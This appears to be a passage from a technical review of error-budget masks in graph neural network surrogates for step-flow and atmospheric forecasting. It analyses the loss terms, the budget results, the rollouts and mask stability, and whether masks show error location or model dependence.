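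The scattered atmospheric masks that Raut and colleagues obtained at λ = 10⁻¹ and 10⁻² may show a related effect. They suggest that a strong budget term makes training select individual high-error outliers wherever they lie, at the expense of connected patches. That requires the outliers to exist already, but the model may have created some of them. When the inside weight is strongly negative, the gate's gradient turns the projection vector towards nodes where stronger features would raise the masked error, and these nodes need not line up with jet streams or fronts. Plotting the baseline's errors beside the scattered masks would help to decide between the two explanations.

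Error tagging does not have to create this incentive. If the budget were computed from the frozen baseline's errors, the module could not raise it by changing its own forecast. Zeros and ones would give this budget no gradient, but the program could use the nodes' scores instead, scaled to add up to a fixed total. Only the first of the three changes, moving the mask, would then raise the budget.

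### The argument for a negative λ

Barwey and colleagues looked for a value of λ that a user could set before training and that would give a high budget without losing the baseline's accuracy. They reason that, in the ideal case, the mask holds all the error and the whole loss is zero. Then B = 1 and the budget part of the loss is also 1, so 0 = L + λ and λ = −L. For L they use the baseline's final training loss, L₀, which gives λ = −2.46 × 10⁻⁴.

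A negative λ in front of 1/B would reward low budgets, and reward them without limit as B approached zero. They therefore replace 1/B by B itself, and the loss becomes

$$L-L_0B$$

A higher budget lowers this loss, as it should, but the reasoning that led to the loss is flawed. Training minimizes the loss, whether or not the minimum is zero, and adding a constant doesn't change the gradients. For example, L + μ(1 − B), with μ a positive number, differs from L − μB only by the constant μ, so training on either would produce the same model. But at B = 1 the first version equals L for any μ, so setting it to zero doesn't determine μ.

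Zero is not the minimum of L − L₀B either. If a model has half the baseline's error and a budget of 0.6, L − L₀B is −0.1 L₀. The argument also relies on a perfect forecast in one step but uses the error of an imperfect forecast in the next. With a perfect forecast in both steps, L and λ would be zero.

The choice is a sensible one all the same, for a reason that the weights make visible. The same calculation as before, applied to L − L₀B, gives

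$$\text{inside: }\;1-\frac{L_0(1-B)}{L}\qquad\qquad\text{outside: }\;1+\frac{L_0B}{L}$$

When the augmented model is as accurate as the baseline, L = L₀, and the weights reduce to B inside the mask and 1 + B outside it, or 0.5 and 1.5 for a budget of 0.5. The inside weight is then positive for any mask that holds some error, so adding error to the mask never lowers the loss.

The inside weight becomes negative only when L is below (1 − B)L₀, which is always less than the baseline's error. For a typical snapshot, the loss can therefore reward the model for losing some of its improvement over the baseline, but never for making the forecast worse than the baseline's.

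Poor masks do no harm with this form either. At a budget of 0.06, its inside weight is 0.06, compared with −97 for the inverse form with λ = 10⁻⁴. However, it pushes less strongly to improve a poor mask, because B has a constant slope, whereas 1/B is steepest near zero.

In testing, this setting produced budgets comparable to those of the λ = 10⁻⁴ model. Barwey and colleagues suggest that this is because 2.46 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ are of the same order of magnitude. But the two numbers multiply different things, so they can't be compared directly. Near a budget of 0.5, the inverse form would give the same weights, 0.5 and 1.5, with λ = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. By this measure, the negative setting is somewhat weaker than the weakest setting among the other models, which is consistent with the report that its training error matched the baseline's.

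The budget term can still reward worse forecasts on easy snapshots, because L₀ is an average over the whole training set. For example, a snapshot with a quarter of the average error and a budget of 0.5 has an inside weight of −1, so increasing its error lowers the loss. Setting L₀ separately for each snapshot, to the frozen baseline's error on it, would fix this but require one extra forecast per training step.

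### The budget term in the FIGNN paper

Raut and colleagues add up one budget term per variable. Their printed equation defines the budget as the mean squared error between the forecast and the target after both are multiplied by the mask. This is the amount of error on the masked nodes, a in the calculation above. Unlike the earlier loss, the equation does not divide this amount by the total error.

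For a single variable, the printed loss is

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{BL}=a+b+\frac{\lambda}{a}$$

Halving all the squared errors doubles the budget term when it divides by an amount, a, but leaves it unchanged when it divides by a share. With an amount, a goes to zero as the forecast becomes perfect, and the loss goes to infinity. Because the outside weight is exactly 1, reducing errors outside the mask does not lower the printed term. The term falls only if the mask moves or the errors under it grow.

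For any fixed share B, the printed loss is lowest at

$$L=\sqrt{\lambda/B}$$

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and all the error inside the mask, this error is 0.01. The step-flow baseline of Barwey and colleagues had an error of 2.46 × 10⁻⁴, about forty times smaller. If a model of that quality were trained further on the printed loss with the same λ and a budget of 0.5, the inside weight would be about −6,600. The model's error would grow steadily until it was about forty times as large, if the network could produce errors that large.

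The paper's results make it unlikely that training followed the printed equation. The text and the captions of the budget plots describe the budget as a share of the forecast error, and Raut and colleagues present their term as an extension of the earlier one, which also used a share. This evidence is only suggestive, because a program could compute a share for the plots and something else for training. The plotted budgets rise with λ, but this doesn't show which version was used either, because inflating the masked error would raise the share under both.

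The forecasts are better evidence. Raut and colleagues show an atmospheric rollout from a model with RF 16 and λ = 10⁻⁴. If they scaled each variable to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, and L is the average over the four variables, the printed loss is lowest when each variable's masked error, averaged over the whole globe, is 0.02. The mask covers a sixteenth of the nodes, so the squared error on a masked node would average 0.32, a typical error of more than half a standard deviation at every step. Errors that large would make a rollout incoherent almost immediately. The published rollout remains coherent for many steps, though the wind fields are blurred by the twentieth.

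The model was most likely trained on a share, and the equation leaves out the division. This would not be the only omission in *FIGNN*, whose equations also leave out the multiplication by the node scores. But the evidence is indirect and depends on how the data were scaled. Implementing the loss as printed would train a network to make errors.

Even with shares, the budget term is stronger than λ suggests, because it is summed over the variables while L is averaged over them. In the four-variable atmosphere model, each variable's error is divided by four but its budget term is not, which has the same effect on that variable as making λ four times as large. The value of λ above which inflating a variable's errors lowers the total loss is therefore a quarter of what it would be for that variable alone. On the step flow, which has two variables, it is half. This limit is lowest for variables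 that the baseline predicts well, so a single λ for all of them may be harmless for the wind and still reward extra errors in the temperature.

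## How much of the error do the masks capture, and at what cost?

On the step flow, a budget mask can capture about half of the one-step forecast error with a sixteenth of the nodes, while the forecast stays about as accurate as the baseline's. A random mask of that size would capture about 6%. Larger values of λ raise the budget further but make the forecast less accurate, and in a rollout the high budgets last only a few steps.

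### Budgets on the step flow

Barwey and colleagues trained mask modules with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and −L₀, and tested them on the ten runs they had left out of training. Neighbouring runs differ in Reynolds number by only about 1,020 on average, so the test flows closely resemble the training flows.

Most of the budgets appear as curves, and the text gives only two approximate figures. With no budget term, a mask at RF 4 captured roughly half of the error. With λ = −L₀, a mask at RF 16 captured close to half of it in a test run at a Reynolds number of 35,392. The second result is much stronger, because a random mask would capture 25% of the error at RF 4 but only 6% at RF 16. The average squared error at a masked node was about three times that at an unmasked node at RF 4, and about fifteen times at RF 16.

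Barwey and colleagues report the RF 4 figure inconsistently. In the text, they attribute it to RF 4 and say that budgets fall as RF rises, but in the caption of the same plot they give RF 16 for every model. If the caption were right, a module with no budget term would already hold eight times as much error as a random mask, and the term could add little. The text is probably right, because in the run at 35,392 the budget for λ = −L₀ was near 50% and consistently above the budget for λ = 0 at the same RF. The λ = 0 mask at RF 16 must therefore have held less than half of the error, at least in that run.

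At RF 16, the settings compare like this:

| λ | One-step budget | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below half | Better than the baseline |
| −L₀ | Close to half | About the same as the baseline |
| 10⁻⁴ | Comparable to −L₀ | Close to the baseline |
| 10⁻³ | Higher | Worse |
| 10⁻² | Highest, more than half in most cases | Worst |

The budget rises more between λ = 0 and 10⁻⁴ than between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². This is encouraging, because 10⁻⁴ is just below the value (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴) above which larger errors inside the mask lower the loss. At λ = 0 the mask includes patches far downstream, while at λ = 10⁻⁴ more of its nodes are near the step, particularly around the corner where the flow separates. So the first rise in the budget probably comes at least partly from a better-placed mask. Above 10⁻⁴, the masks look much the same while the budget and the forecast error both increase.

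All these budgets weight every cell equally, whatever its size. The mesh's smallest cells are near the step, so a mask there covers much less than a sixteenth of the channel's area. An engineer who cares about error per square metre would have to weight each cell by its area, which would change both the budget and the chance level.

### Harder comparisons than a random mask

Beating a random mask on this flow is easy because much of the channel contains a smooth stream that changes little between snapshots, and anyone who knows the flow would look for errors behind the step. Neither paper compares its masks with the simple alternatives an engineer might use.

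The trained mask has not been compared with the best possible mask of the same size. Once the solver's next snapshot is available, a program can build that best mask by ranking the nodes by their actual errors and keeping the top sixteenth. If the best mask held 55% of the error, a trained mask that met a 50% budget would be nearly perfect, but if it held 95%, the trained mask would be missing almost half of the error that a mask of that size could hold.

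This upper limit is partly out of reach, however, because the hindsight mask also profits from luck. Suppose the misses in the two velocity components were independent random noise, equally strong at every node. The squared error at a node would then follow an exponential distribution, and the largest fraction p of the errors would hold a share of the total equal to

$$p\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

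For p = 1/16 this is 24%. No rule could find those nodes in advance, since every node would be equally likely to have a large error. A mask chosen beforehand would capture only 6% on average, so a gap between a trained mask and the hindsight mask doesn't necessarily mean the trained mask is bad.

A fixed map would be a more practical baseline. It needs only the average error at each node over the training runs, and it marks the sixteenth of nodes with the highest averages in every snapshot. It might do quite well, because the difficult region always lies behind the step. If it captured 45% of the error, the trained mask's ability to follow the vortices would add only about five percentage points. But the fixed map would be useless on a new geometry.

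A velocity-gradient rule, which marks the cells where velocity changes most steeply, would work on any geometry and needs no training. Refinement codes already use similar rules, and Barwey and colleagues mention steep changes in pressure and density as typical reasons for tagging a cell. In the step flow, the steepest velocity changes away from the walls are in the layer between the fast stream and the slow pocket beneath it, where the masks also tend to be.

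A surrogate can also predict its own error directly, as the one in *Error-Driven Graph Augmentation for Mesh-Based PDE Surrogates* does with a second output. An engineer could rank the predicted errors to get a mask of any size. Unlike a budget mask, this output can also indicate whether the whole forecast is good or bad. Without comparisons to such alternatives, the published budgets show that the masks find the difficult part of the flow, but not that a budget loss is needed to find it.

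### The loss of accuracy

Barwey and colleagues measure forecast error as a percentage of the inlet speed, so that errors in slow and fast flows can be compared. Without the budget term, the augmented model has a smaller one-step error than the baseline at every test Reynolds number. The improvement shrinks as RF rises, because the module's message-passing layer then works on fewer nodes. Adding the budget term raises the error at every test Reynolds number, and a larger λ raises it more.

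The differences grow in a rollout. At λ = 10⁻², the forecast departs from the solver's result much earlier than at the other settings. At λ = −L₀, the forecast still resembles the baseline's at later steps, and Barwey and colleagues recommend this setting to users who want error tagging without losing accuracy.

But comparing only with the baseline understates what the user gives up. The module roughly doubles the runtime. With λ = 0, the user gets a better forecast in return, but with λ = −L₀, the forecast is only about as good as the one the user already had. The higher budget therefore also means giving up the improvement that the extra layers could have brought. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the mask is than a fixed map or a gradient rule, both of which would leave the forecast unchanged.

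### Budgets in a rollout

The budgets hold up less well when a surrogate starts from its own earlier forecast, as it does in use, than in a one-step test, which always starts from a correct snapshot. In the run at 35,392, models with larger λ had higher budgets for the first few rollout steps, but these then drifted towards the budgets of the model with no budget term. Raut and colleagues found the same pattern for FIGNN on both the step flow and the atmosphere. With a large λ the budget starts high and falls, while with a small λ it starts lower and stays steadier.

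Both papers attribute the decline to the build-up of errors over successive steps, which neither training loss accounts for. This build-up could lower the budget in two different ways. In one, the flow carries old errors out of the masked area. If every step adds one unit of error inside the mask, and each unit drifts out after two steps, the mask holds all the error at first but only two of the ten units after ten steps. The budget has then fallen to 0.2, even though the mask still marks where new error arises.

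Alternatively, the mask may be getting worse because it depends on a forecast that looks less and less like the training flows. One could separate the two effects by restarting the solver from the surrogate's forecast at, say, step 20, running it for one surrogate step, and computing how much of the new error falls inside the mask. Neither paper reports this measurement.

The difference between where errors start and where they later drift matters a lot for mesh refinement, since an engineer would rather refine the place where they start. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where the current forecast is wrong, and for that purpose the mask stops being a good guide after a few steps.

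### Masks on a ramp and a cube

Barwey and Maulik tested only the step in the first version of their paper. For the journal version, published in January 2025, Barwey and colleagues also applied the trained models to two shapes absent from the training data, an angled ramp and a cube mounted on the channel wall. These two shapes are the most demanding test in either paper, because the test runs on the step differ from the training runs only in Reynolds number.

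The flow separates and leaves a recirculating pocket on both the ramp and the step, and their meshes have about the same number of cells. The ramp masks covered connected patches in parts of the channel corresponding to those on the step. As λ increased, they shifted towards the separation point and held more of the error, as the step masks had.

On the cube, the masks still formed connected patches, generally in places with large errors, but they hardly changed with λ, and the increase in captured error was much less apparent. Barwey and colleagues suggest that the large overall errors on the cube are responsible. In rollouts, the errors on the cube were about ten times larger than on the step or the ramp. The stream hits the front of the cube head-on, which never happens in the training flows, and the mesh around it changes more abruptly from fine to coarse cells.

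This is a serious limitation for a warning system, because the budget term made the least difference on the geometry where the forecasts were worst. The result makes sense because the model chooses its mask using a projection vector, which training turned towards features that accompany errors on the step, such as those of separating flow. The model could not learn from this training which features accompany errors in front of an obstacle.

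The comparison also rests largely on looking at masks next to plots of the error. Barwey and colleagues report no budgets for the ramp or the cube, so it isn't clear how far the masks there exceed the chance level. A gradient rule would have been an especially useful comparison on these shapes because it doesn't depend on the training geometry.

### Counting patches as a warning

During rollouts, Barwey and colleagues noticed another possible warning sign. At the highest test Reynolds number, the mask started as a few connected patches, but after 16 rollout steps parts of it had broken up into a fine checkerboard. They call this break-up "decoherence" and measure it by counting the patches. The forecasts near the step became unstable at around 20 rollout steps.

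They first copy the mask onto a regular grid with cells one-fiftieth of the step height wide. DBSCAN, a standard clustering program, then groups marked cells within three cell widths of one another and ignores groups that are too small. Patches separated by less than about 6% of the step height therefore count as one. The number of groups is two for a mask with two solid patches and much higher for one broken into many separate specks.

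When every forecast started from a correct snapshot, the count stayed roughly steady. In rollouts it rose, and early on its curves had a similar shape to those of the forecast error. Both the count and the error were higher at higher Reynolds numbers. Barwey and colleagues found this on all three geometries, using three starting conditions at each of three Reynolds numbers, and propose the count as a stand-in for the overall forecast error. This would be useful because a mask of fixed size can't otherwise indicate how large the error is.

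But the count did not track error size across geometries. In rollouts, the cube's counts changed in much the same way as those of the step and the ramp, although its errors were ten times larger. An alarm threshold set on the step would therefore let through far larger errors on the cube. Barwey and colleagues don't test a threshold, so the number of missed failures and false alarms is unknown.

The mask may also be unnecessary for this purpose. It depends on the current flow, so a checkerboard in the mask probably reflects a checkerboard in the forecast velocities, which a program could measure directly. Almost any quantity that increases during a rollout will somewhat resemble the error curve, so the mask count would have to track the error better than a simple measure of roughness does.

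Barwey and colleagues computed the count with the λ = 0 model, whose training never rewarded the mask for containing error, so the count provides no evidence about the budget term. If the warning works, it comes from the selection layer, and a user could have it without the drop in accuracy that an error-budget loss causes.

### How stable are the masks?

If two equally accurate models marked different places, it would be hard to know which mask to trust. Barwey and colleagues ran two stability checks, both with λ = 0 and RF 16.

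The first was replacing tanh with ReLU, after which the mask lost some of its patches far downstream. Barwey and colleagues suspect that the ReLU model's higher loss explains most of the difference, and point out that the models with larger λ also had higher losses and lost their downstream patches. This complicates the earlier evidence about λ, because the mask's shift towards the step may come partly from a less accurate module, and only partly from the budget term steering it to where the error is. The model with λ = 10⁻⁴ is the best evidence against this explanation, because its accuracy stayed close to the baseline's.

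The second check compared thirty versions of one model. Barwey and colleagues took a fully trained module, continued training it with a very small learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and saved the weights after each update. They gave all thirty versions the same input and computed the standard deviation of the mask values at each node, which is 0 if all versions agree and 0.5 if half of them select the node. The masks were fairly stable for about 30 rollout steps. By rollout step 50 they disagreed noticeably, mostly near the physical step.

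These thirty models are small perturbations of a single trained model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Tiny changes to the projection vector can swap only nodes whose scores are close to the cutoff, so most of the mask would stay the same even if the original choice of region had been arbitrary. Thirty independent trainings from different random starting values would be a much better test, because they might produce different projection vectors that mark different regions with equally good forecasts. Also retraining the baseline would show whether the masks reflect the flow or one particular network's features.

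The FIGNN experiments provide somewhat better evidence. Raut and colleagues compare step-flow masks at RF 16, 8 and 4, which presumably come from separately trained modules. At all three sizes, and for both velocity components, the marked nodes are in the separated region just downstream of the step. None are in the middle of the channel or along the smooth upper wall. Larger masks only extend the same patches. However, the models share one frozen baseline, and the example is a single snapshot at the lowest Reynolds number in the data, where forecasting is easiest.

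### FIGNN on the atmosphere

Raut and colleagues took their atmospheric data from a model called SPEEDY. Its grid has 4,608 nodes, spaced every 3.75 degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 400 kilometres apart at the equator. They trained on 7,442 atmospheric states and tested on 826. At RF 16, each of the four variables has its own mask of 288 nodes.

They also repeated the step-flow experiment with 7,980 snapshots for training and 401 for testing. This split is much less demanding than the earlier one, which kept half of the runs for testing. If the 401 snapshots were drawn at random from all twenty runs, nearly every one would be 0.0001 seconds away from a training snapshot.

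On both data sets, FIGNN with a small λ or none reached a training loss as low as the baseline's or lower, and larger values of λ raised the loss. The low loss is unsurprising because the atmosphere version of FIGNN has more than seven times as many parameters as its baseline. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same extra layers without the masks. The increase with larger λ may come partly from the budget terms themselves. If the plotted loss includes these terms and each budget is a share, every variable adds at least λ to the loss. At λ = 10⁻¹, the four atmospheric variables would add at least 0.4 even with perfect masks.

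The budgets rose with λ for every atmospheric variable. Some variables consistently had higher budgets than others, and Raut and colleagues infer that the model prioritizes those with larger or more changeable errors. But each budget is a share of one variable's own error, and the loss weights all four shares equally. A high budget for humidity, for instance, would more likely mean that its errors are concentrated in a few places. If the temperature errors were spread evenly over the globe, no mask of 288 nodes could capture much more than 6% of them.

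Raut and colleagues describe the total budget as the share of the overall error on the nodes that the variable-specific masks select. How much of the error random masks would capture depends on how errors are counted. If each variable's error counts only under its own mask, random masks would capture 6%. If an error counts when any of the four masks covers its node, four independent random masks would capture about 23%, and a total budget of 40% would be much less impressive.

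FIGNN's main claimed advantage is that separate masks serve each variable better than a shared one. The step-flow masks do differ sensibly, with the streamwise mask covering the core of the reversed flow and the vertical mask following the vortices as they roll up. But Raut and colleagues report no single-mask model trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much more error the separate masks capture. Even a simple swap, such as measuring how much of the humidity error falls inside the temperature mask, would help.

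### Scattered masks and connected bands

Changing λ alters the masks much more visibly for the atmosphere than for the step flow. Raut and colleagues show the masks for one atmospheric state at RF 16, with λ ranging from 10⁻¹ down to 0. At 10⁻¹ and 10⁻², the marked nodes are scattered over much of the globe. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, they form long bands, which Raut and colleagues identify with the mid-latitude jet stream, tropical convection and fronts in the boundary layer. They consider these two settings the best balance between budget and interpretability, even though the budgets are lower.

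They explain the bands as a trade-off in training, with a lower budget in exchange for connected patches. But the loss contains only the forecast error and the budget terms, so it doesn't reward connected patches. A likelier reason is that neighbouring nodes usually have similar features and therefore similar scores, so a mask tends to form patches unless training pushes it towards features that differ sharply from node to node. A strong budget term may do that, either because the largest errors really are at isolated nodes or because the term itself has created errors there.

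Connected masks are more practical for mesh refinement, because placing a block of finer grid over each of hundreds of separate cells would be wasteful. A lower λ also gives a more accurate forecast. An engineer might well choose λ = 10⁻⁴ for these reasons without looking at the masks.

Choosing λ because the masks look like known weather patterns is more problematic, because it selects for plausibility. Raut and colleagues prefer the settings, out of five, whose masks a meteorologist would recognise, and then cite the match with atmospheric physics as confirmation of the method. The match is weak evidence because they selected for it. The scattered masks came from the same architecture and data and held more of the error, so they were better error maps. If a model's errors were scattered, this way of choosing λ would favour a mask that didn't show it.

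Recognising a pattern also leaves much room for interpretation. The wind data are for a height of about 5.5 kilometres, well above the boundary layer (the lowest kilometre or so of air, which the ground affects directly), so a band in a wind mask can't directly show a boundary-layer front. Wind, temperature and humidity all vary in long bands around the globe, so almost any smooth selection rule would produce bands that line up with something in the atmosphere.

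Some real errors may also have a shape that no meteorologist would look for. Raut and colleagues write in one place that edges join cells adjacent on the sphere, and in another that each node connects to its ten nearest neighbours on a flat map, where the left and right margins are far apart even though they meet on the globe. If the model used the flat-map connections, it would have trouble forecasting weather that crosses the seam. A good error mask should then mark a straight north–south line there, which would show the developers the problem even though it doesn't look like a weather pattern.

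It would be better to fix the rule for selecting λ before looking at any masks, for instance by taking the largest λ that keeps the forecast error on validation data within 2% of the baseline's. If bands along the jet stream still appeared, they would at least not be the result of choosing λ after seeing the masks.

### Later work

No independent group seems to have published a replication of either set of experiments as of December 2026. FIGNN comes closest, since it tests the step flow again and also finds that budgets rise with λ and fall during rollouts. But Maulik and Barwey co-authored both papers, and FIGNN differs from the earlier model in its architecture, data split and possibly its loss.

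Related work has different aims. *Error-Driven Graph Augmentation* uses the error map to place edges, so an engineer can judge it by whether the forecasts improve. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) interprets graph-based flow surrogates with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's internal features as combinations of a few simpler ones. It aims to steer the model by intervening on those features, and it describes the internal representations of existing surrogates as "largely opaque".

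## Does a model rely on the places where its forecast fails?

Not necessarily. A network can compute the forecast for one node almost entirely from velocities at other nodes, and the forecast can be wrong because of something that was never in the input. A mask drawn on a mesh can therefore seem to answer three separate questions:

- **Error location:** where is the forecast wrong?
- **Dependence:** which inputs would change the forecast if they were different?
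- **Cause:** which input, or which omission from the model, made the forecast wrong?

Forecast error and the model's dependence on its inputs are easy to confuse because each node has both an input velocity, from the current snapshot, and an output velocity, in the forecast. A plotted mask looks the same whichever of the two it refers to. The error budget is a share of the error in the output velocities, while dependence concerns the input velocities.

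Barwey and colleagues describe the marked nodes as "responsible for a majority of the forecasting error". This sounds like a claim about cause, but the error budget measures only where the error occurs.

The question that matters depends on how the mask is used. A warning system needs the location of the errors. Raut and colleagues also suggest using the masks to place sensors, but a new sensor improves an input, so its best position depends on which inputs the forecast relies on. An engineer repairing the model needs to know what causes the errors.

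### A pipe with five cells

Suppose water moves to the right along a pipe, one cell per time step. The temperatures in five cells are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the water about to enter cell 1 has a known temperature of 1. The model forecasts by copying each temperature one cell to the right. In the real pipe, the temperatures move the same way, but a heater adds 1 at cell 4.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
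|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Forecast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| True next temperature | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast if the input at cell 4 is 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Forecast if the input at cell 3 is 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All the error is at cell 4, so a one-cell mask there has a budget of 1, the highest possible. But the forecast at cell 4 depends on the input at cell 3, not the input at cell 4. It changes from 3 to 0 when the input at cell 3 is set to zero. Setting the input at cell 4 to zero changes only the forecast at cell 5, which was right.

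The forecast is wrong because the model leaves out the heater. All five inputs were correct, but raising the input at cell 3 from 3 to 4 would make the forecast perfect, because the false temperature would make up for the missing heater. Given the same false temperature, a model that included the heater would wrongly forecast 5 at cell 4.

Weather models have the same ambiguity, because a change that reduces a forecast's error doesn't show whether the error came from the input or the model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) cite their earlier finding that small adjustments to GraphCast's starting state could cut its ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they started a different trained model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted states, its average error fell by 21% at most, so much of the adjustment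 was probably compensating for faults in GraphCast. In the newer study, they kept the original starting state and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead, which reduced its error by about as much as adjusting the starting state had.

The budget therefore does not reward a mask for marking a region that the model depends on but forecasts well. The model depends on cell 3, for example, but forecasts it exactly. Even if the mask had room for two cells, marking cells 3 and 4 would give the same budget as marking cells 1 and 4. When an error comes from missing information, there may be no input region to blame. The mask still marks a fixed number of nodes, so a user looking for the cause of the error will see a region marked anyway.

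Whether a model depends on an input also varies with which output is considered. If the pipe model predicted changes, as the step-flow network does, it would predict a change of 3 − 2 = 1 at cell 4 and add it to the current value of 2, giving a forecast of 3. If the input at cell 4 were 0, it would predict a change of 3, and the forecast would still be 3. The predicted change depends on cell 4, but the forecast does not. A trained network is unlikely to cancel its input this exactly, so some of each node's current velocity will carry over into its forecast, whether or not the node is in the mask.

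### Why the two regions might overlap

The pipe is an extreme case, and there is reason to expect more overlap in the step flow. When Barwey and colleagues allowed fewer marked nodes, the masks dropped the smooth free stream and kept the cavity behind the step. They concluded that the cavity matters more for an accurate forecast, and noted that this fits the baseline's large errors there.

The physics gives this some support. Behind the step, the boundary between fast and slow fluid rolls up into vortices, and small differences in velocity can grow quickly. This makes the area hard to forecast and gives it a strong influence on the flow that follows. If fluid moves only a short distance in one time step, the cavity also contains most of the inputs needed to forecast it.

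The pipe model gives a rough idea of how short that distance has to be. Suppose the errors fill a patch w cells long and the flow moves d cells per step. The forecasts in the patch then depend on an equally long stretch of cells, d cells upstream. The share of the patch that lies in both regions is

$$1-\frac{d}{w}\quad\text{if } d<w,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In the five-cell example, d and w are both 1, so there is no overlap. The nodes of a step-flow mask at RF 16 would make a single square patch about 36 cells across. The overlap would then be 97% at d = 1, 72% at d = 10, and zero at d = 36.

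The distance d is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) number, defined as the wave speed times the time step, divided by the grid spacing (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *CFL-aware edge design for graph neural solvers of hyperbolic transport*). Conventional solvers usually have to keep it small to remain stable, but one step of the network in Barwey and colleagues' experiments covers a hundred solver steps. If the solver let fluid cross at most about one cell per step, the network's d could be as high as 100 where the flow is fastest relative to cell size. It would be far lower in the slow water of the recirculating pocket.

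By this estimate, the overlap should be good deep inside the pocket and poor near the corner of the step, where fast fluid arrives from upstream, but the budget term moves the masks towards that corner. The overlap should also shrink as the Reynolds number rises. All the runs use the same time step, step height and viscosity, so fluid at the highest test Reynolds number travels about two-thirds farther per network step than at the lowest.

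Raut and colleagues write that masks from models trained without a budget term trace the network's "intrinsic predictive attention", and that the budget term steers a mask towards large errors. If the original step-flow mask did show what the model relies on, the budget term moved it away from those places. That would count against using one mask to show both what the model relies on and where its errors are large.

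But the original mask doesn't reliably show which nodes the baseline depends on either. Training selected the mask's nodes because extra processing there made the forecast more accurate, and extra processing helps most where the baseline does badly. It helps little at a node that the baseline relies on heavily but already handles well. This could explain why even the masks trained without a budget term tend to cover difficult parts of the flow.

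### Information from outside the patch

Distance matters in another way, because a graph network can use only the information that its messages carry to a node. Tesán, Iparraguirre and colleagues (2025), in *On the under-reaching phenomenon in message passing neural PDE solvers*, worked out how many rounds of message passing different kinds of physics require. For a wave moving at speed c on a square mesh with spacing Δx, the number of rounds M should satisfy

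$$M>\sqrt{2}\,\frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

where Δt is the time step. The messages then stay ahead of the wave. The factor √2 allows for waves that travel diagonally while the messages can move only along rows and columns.

In their wave experiments, the bound was four rounds on a coarse mesh and eight on a mesh with half the spacing. Networks with too few rounds failed to follow the wave, and adding rounds reduced the relative error by up to a factor of a thousand. All the networks had the same number of parameters, so the improvement came from the longer reach.

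When a network's reach is too short, the cause of an error can be in the input and still have no effect on the forecast where the error occurs. A wave that starts five edges away may arrive at a node within one time step, but a network with two rounds of message passing can't use it to forecast that node. Changing the wave wouldn't change that forecast, so a map of dependence would miss the wave, as would a budget mask centred on the error.

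Giving a network information from farther away doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. Jeong and colleagues trained networks on an equation that produces shocks, then tested them with time steps about one and a half times as long. After thirty forecast steps, the mean squared error was about 0.03, compared with less than 0.01 at the original step length. Giving the network the distance information should move along each edge reduced the error, even in networks with more rounds of message passing. So a network can have the necessary information and use it badly. In that case, an error mask and a map of dependence might overlap well, but the cause would be the rule the network had learned, not a lack of reach.

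Pressure is a harder problem for the step flow. The simulation treats the fluid as incompressible, so a disturbance in one place changes the pressure throughout the channel at once. The pressure equation is elliptic, and Tesán and colleagues conclude that messages need to cross the entire domain for equations of this type. *CORGI* (2025), a paper on particle-based fluid simulation, considers a similar worst case, in which the speed of sound is so high that information can cross the whole domain in one step. It concludes that a few rounds of message passing are too slow.

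Without pressure data, the network must infer the effect of pressure from the velocities. This is possible in principle, because the velocities and the channel's boundary conditions determine the pressure differences in an incompressible flow, but it requires velocities from the whole channel. The network's coarse grids extend its reach, so it may well use some distant velocities to forecast the flow in the cavity. If it does, a compact mask behind the step would leave out velocities that the forecast depends on. It is hard to judge how much this matters, since the effect of a disturbance on pressure weakens with distance.

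The atmospheric model of Raut and colleagues is missing more information, since it has no pressure data either and receives winds from only one level of the atmosphere. If rising air from below changes the wind at that level, the model may have no input that records the rising air. As with the heater in the pipe, the mask can correctly mark where the wind forecast will fail even if none of the marked inputs causes the failure.

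### Evidence from weather models

Experiments on a different kind of network show that a model does not always rely on the places where its forecast has large errors. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, studied ConvCastNet, an image-style network that forecasts global weather in 12-hour steps. Two days into a forecast, its errors were especially large in the tropics relative to the weather's normal variability there. They then replaced the tropical part of the forecast with the actual weather at every step and let the model forecast the rest.

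After eight days, the correction had improved forecasts as far as 10 to 15 degrees of latitude beyond the corrected zone, but it made no significant difference at mid-latitudes. Correcting the lowest layer of the atmosphere helped the mid-latitudes much more. A mask based on those relative errors would have marked much of the tropics, and it would have misled anyone who used it to judge what the mid-latitude forecast relied on.

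This kind of experiment measures dependence and error together. Replacing a forecast that was already correct changes nothing, no matter how much other regions rely on it. So a small effect is good evidence of weak dependence only where the original errors were large, as they were in the tropics.

Perkan and colleagues also examined a forecast of Hurricane Ian, which formed in the central Caribbean in September 2022. They calculated how a small change in the starting wind at each location would alter the forecast error around the storm. For forecasts up to eight days ahead, the influential winds were mostly over the Caribbean. At ten and twelve days, they extended upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe. A mask over the storm would have marked the error in every forecast but missed most of the places that influenced the later ones. The same should happen in a rollout of the step flow, because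 fluid that travels ten cells in one step can travel two hundred in twenty.

These arguments about distance concern the physical flow, but a trained network may depend on different places. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examines a graph network that forecasts weather directly from observations, and uses gradients to find which inputs matter to a 12-hour forecast at a chosen point. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), the resulting patterns of influence made physical sense. But the same paper reports that, in a comparison with a conventional weather model, GraphCast's sensitivities lacked the upstream structure that physics predicts and remained too strong at the perturbed location.

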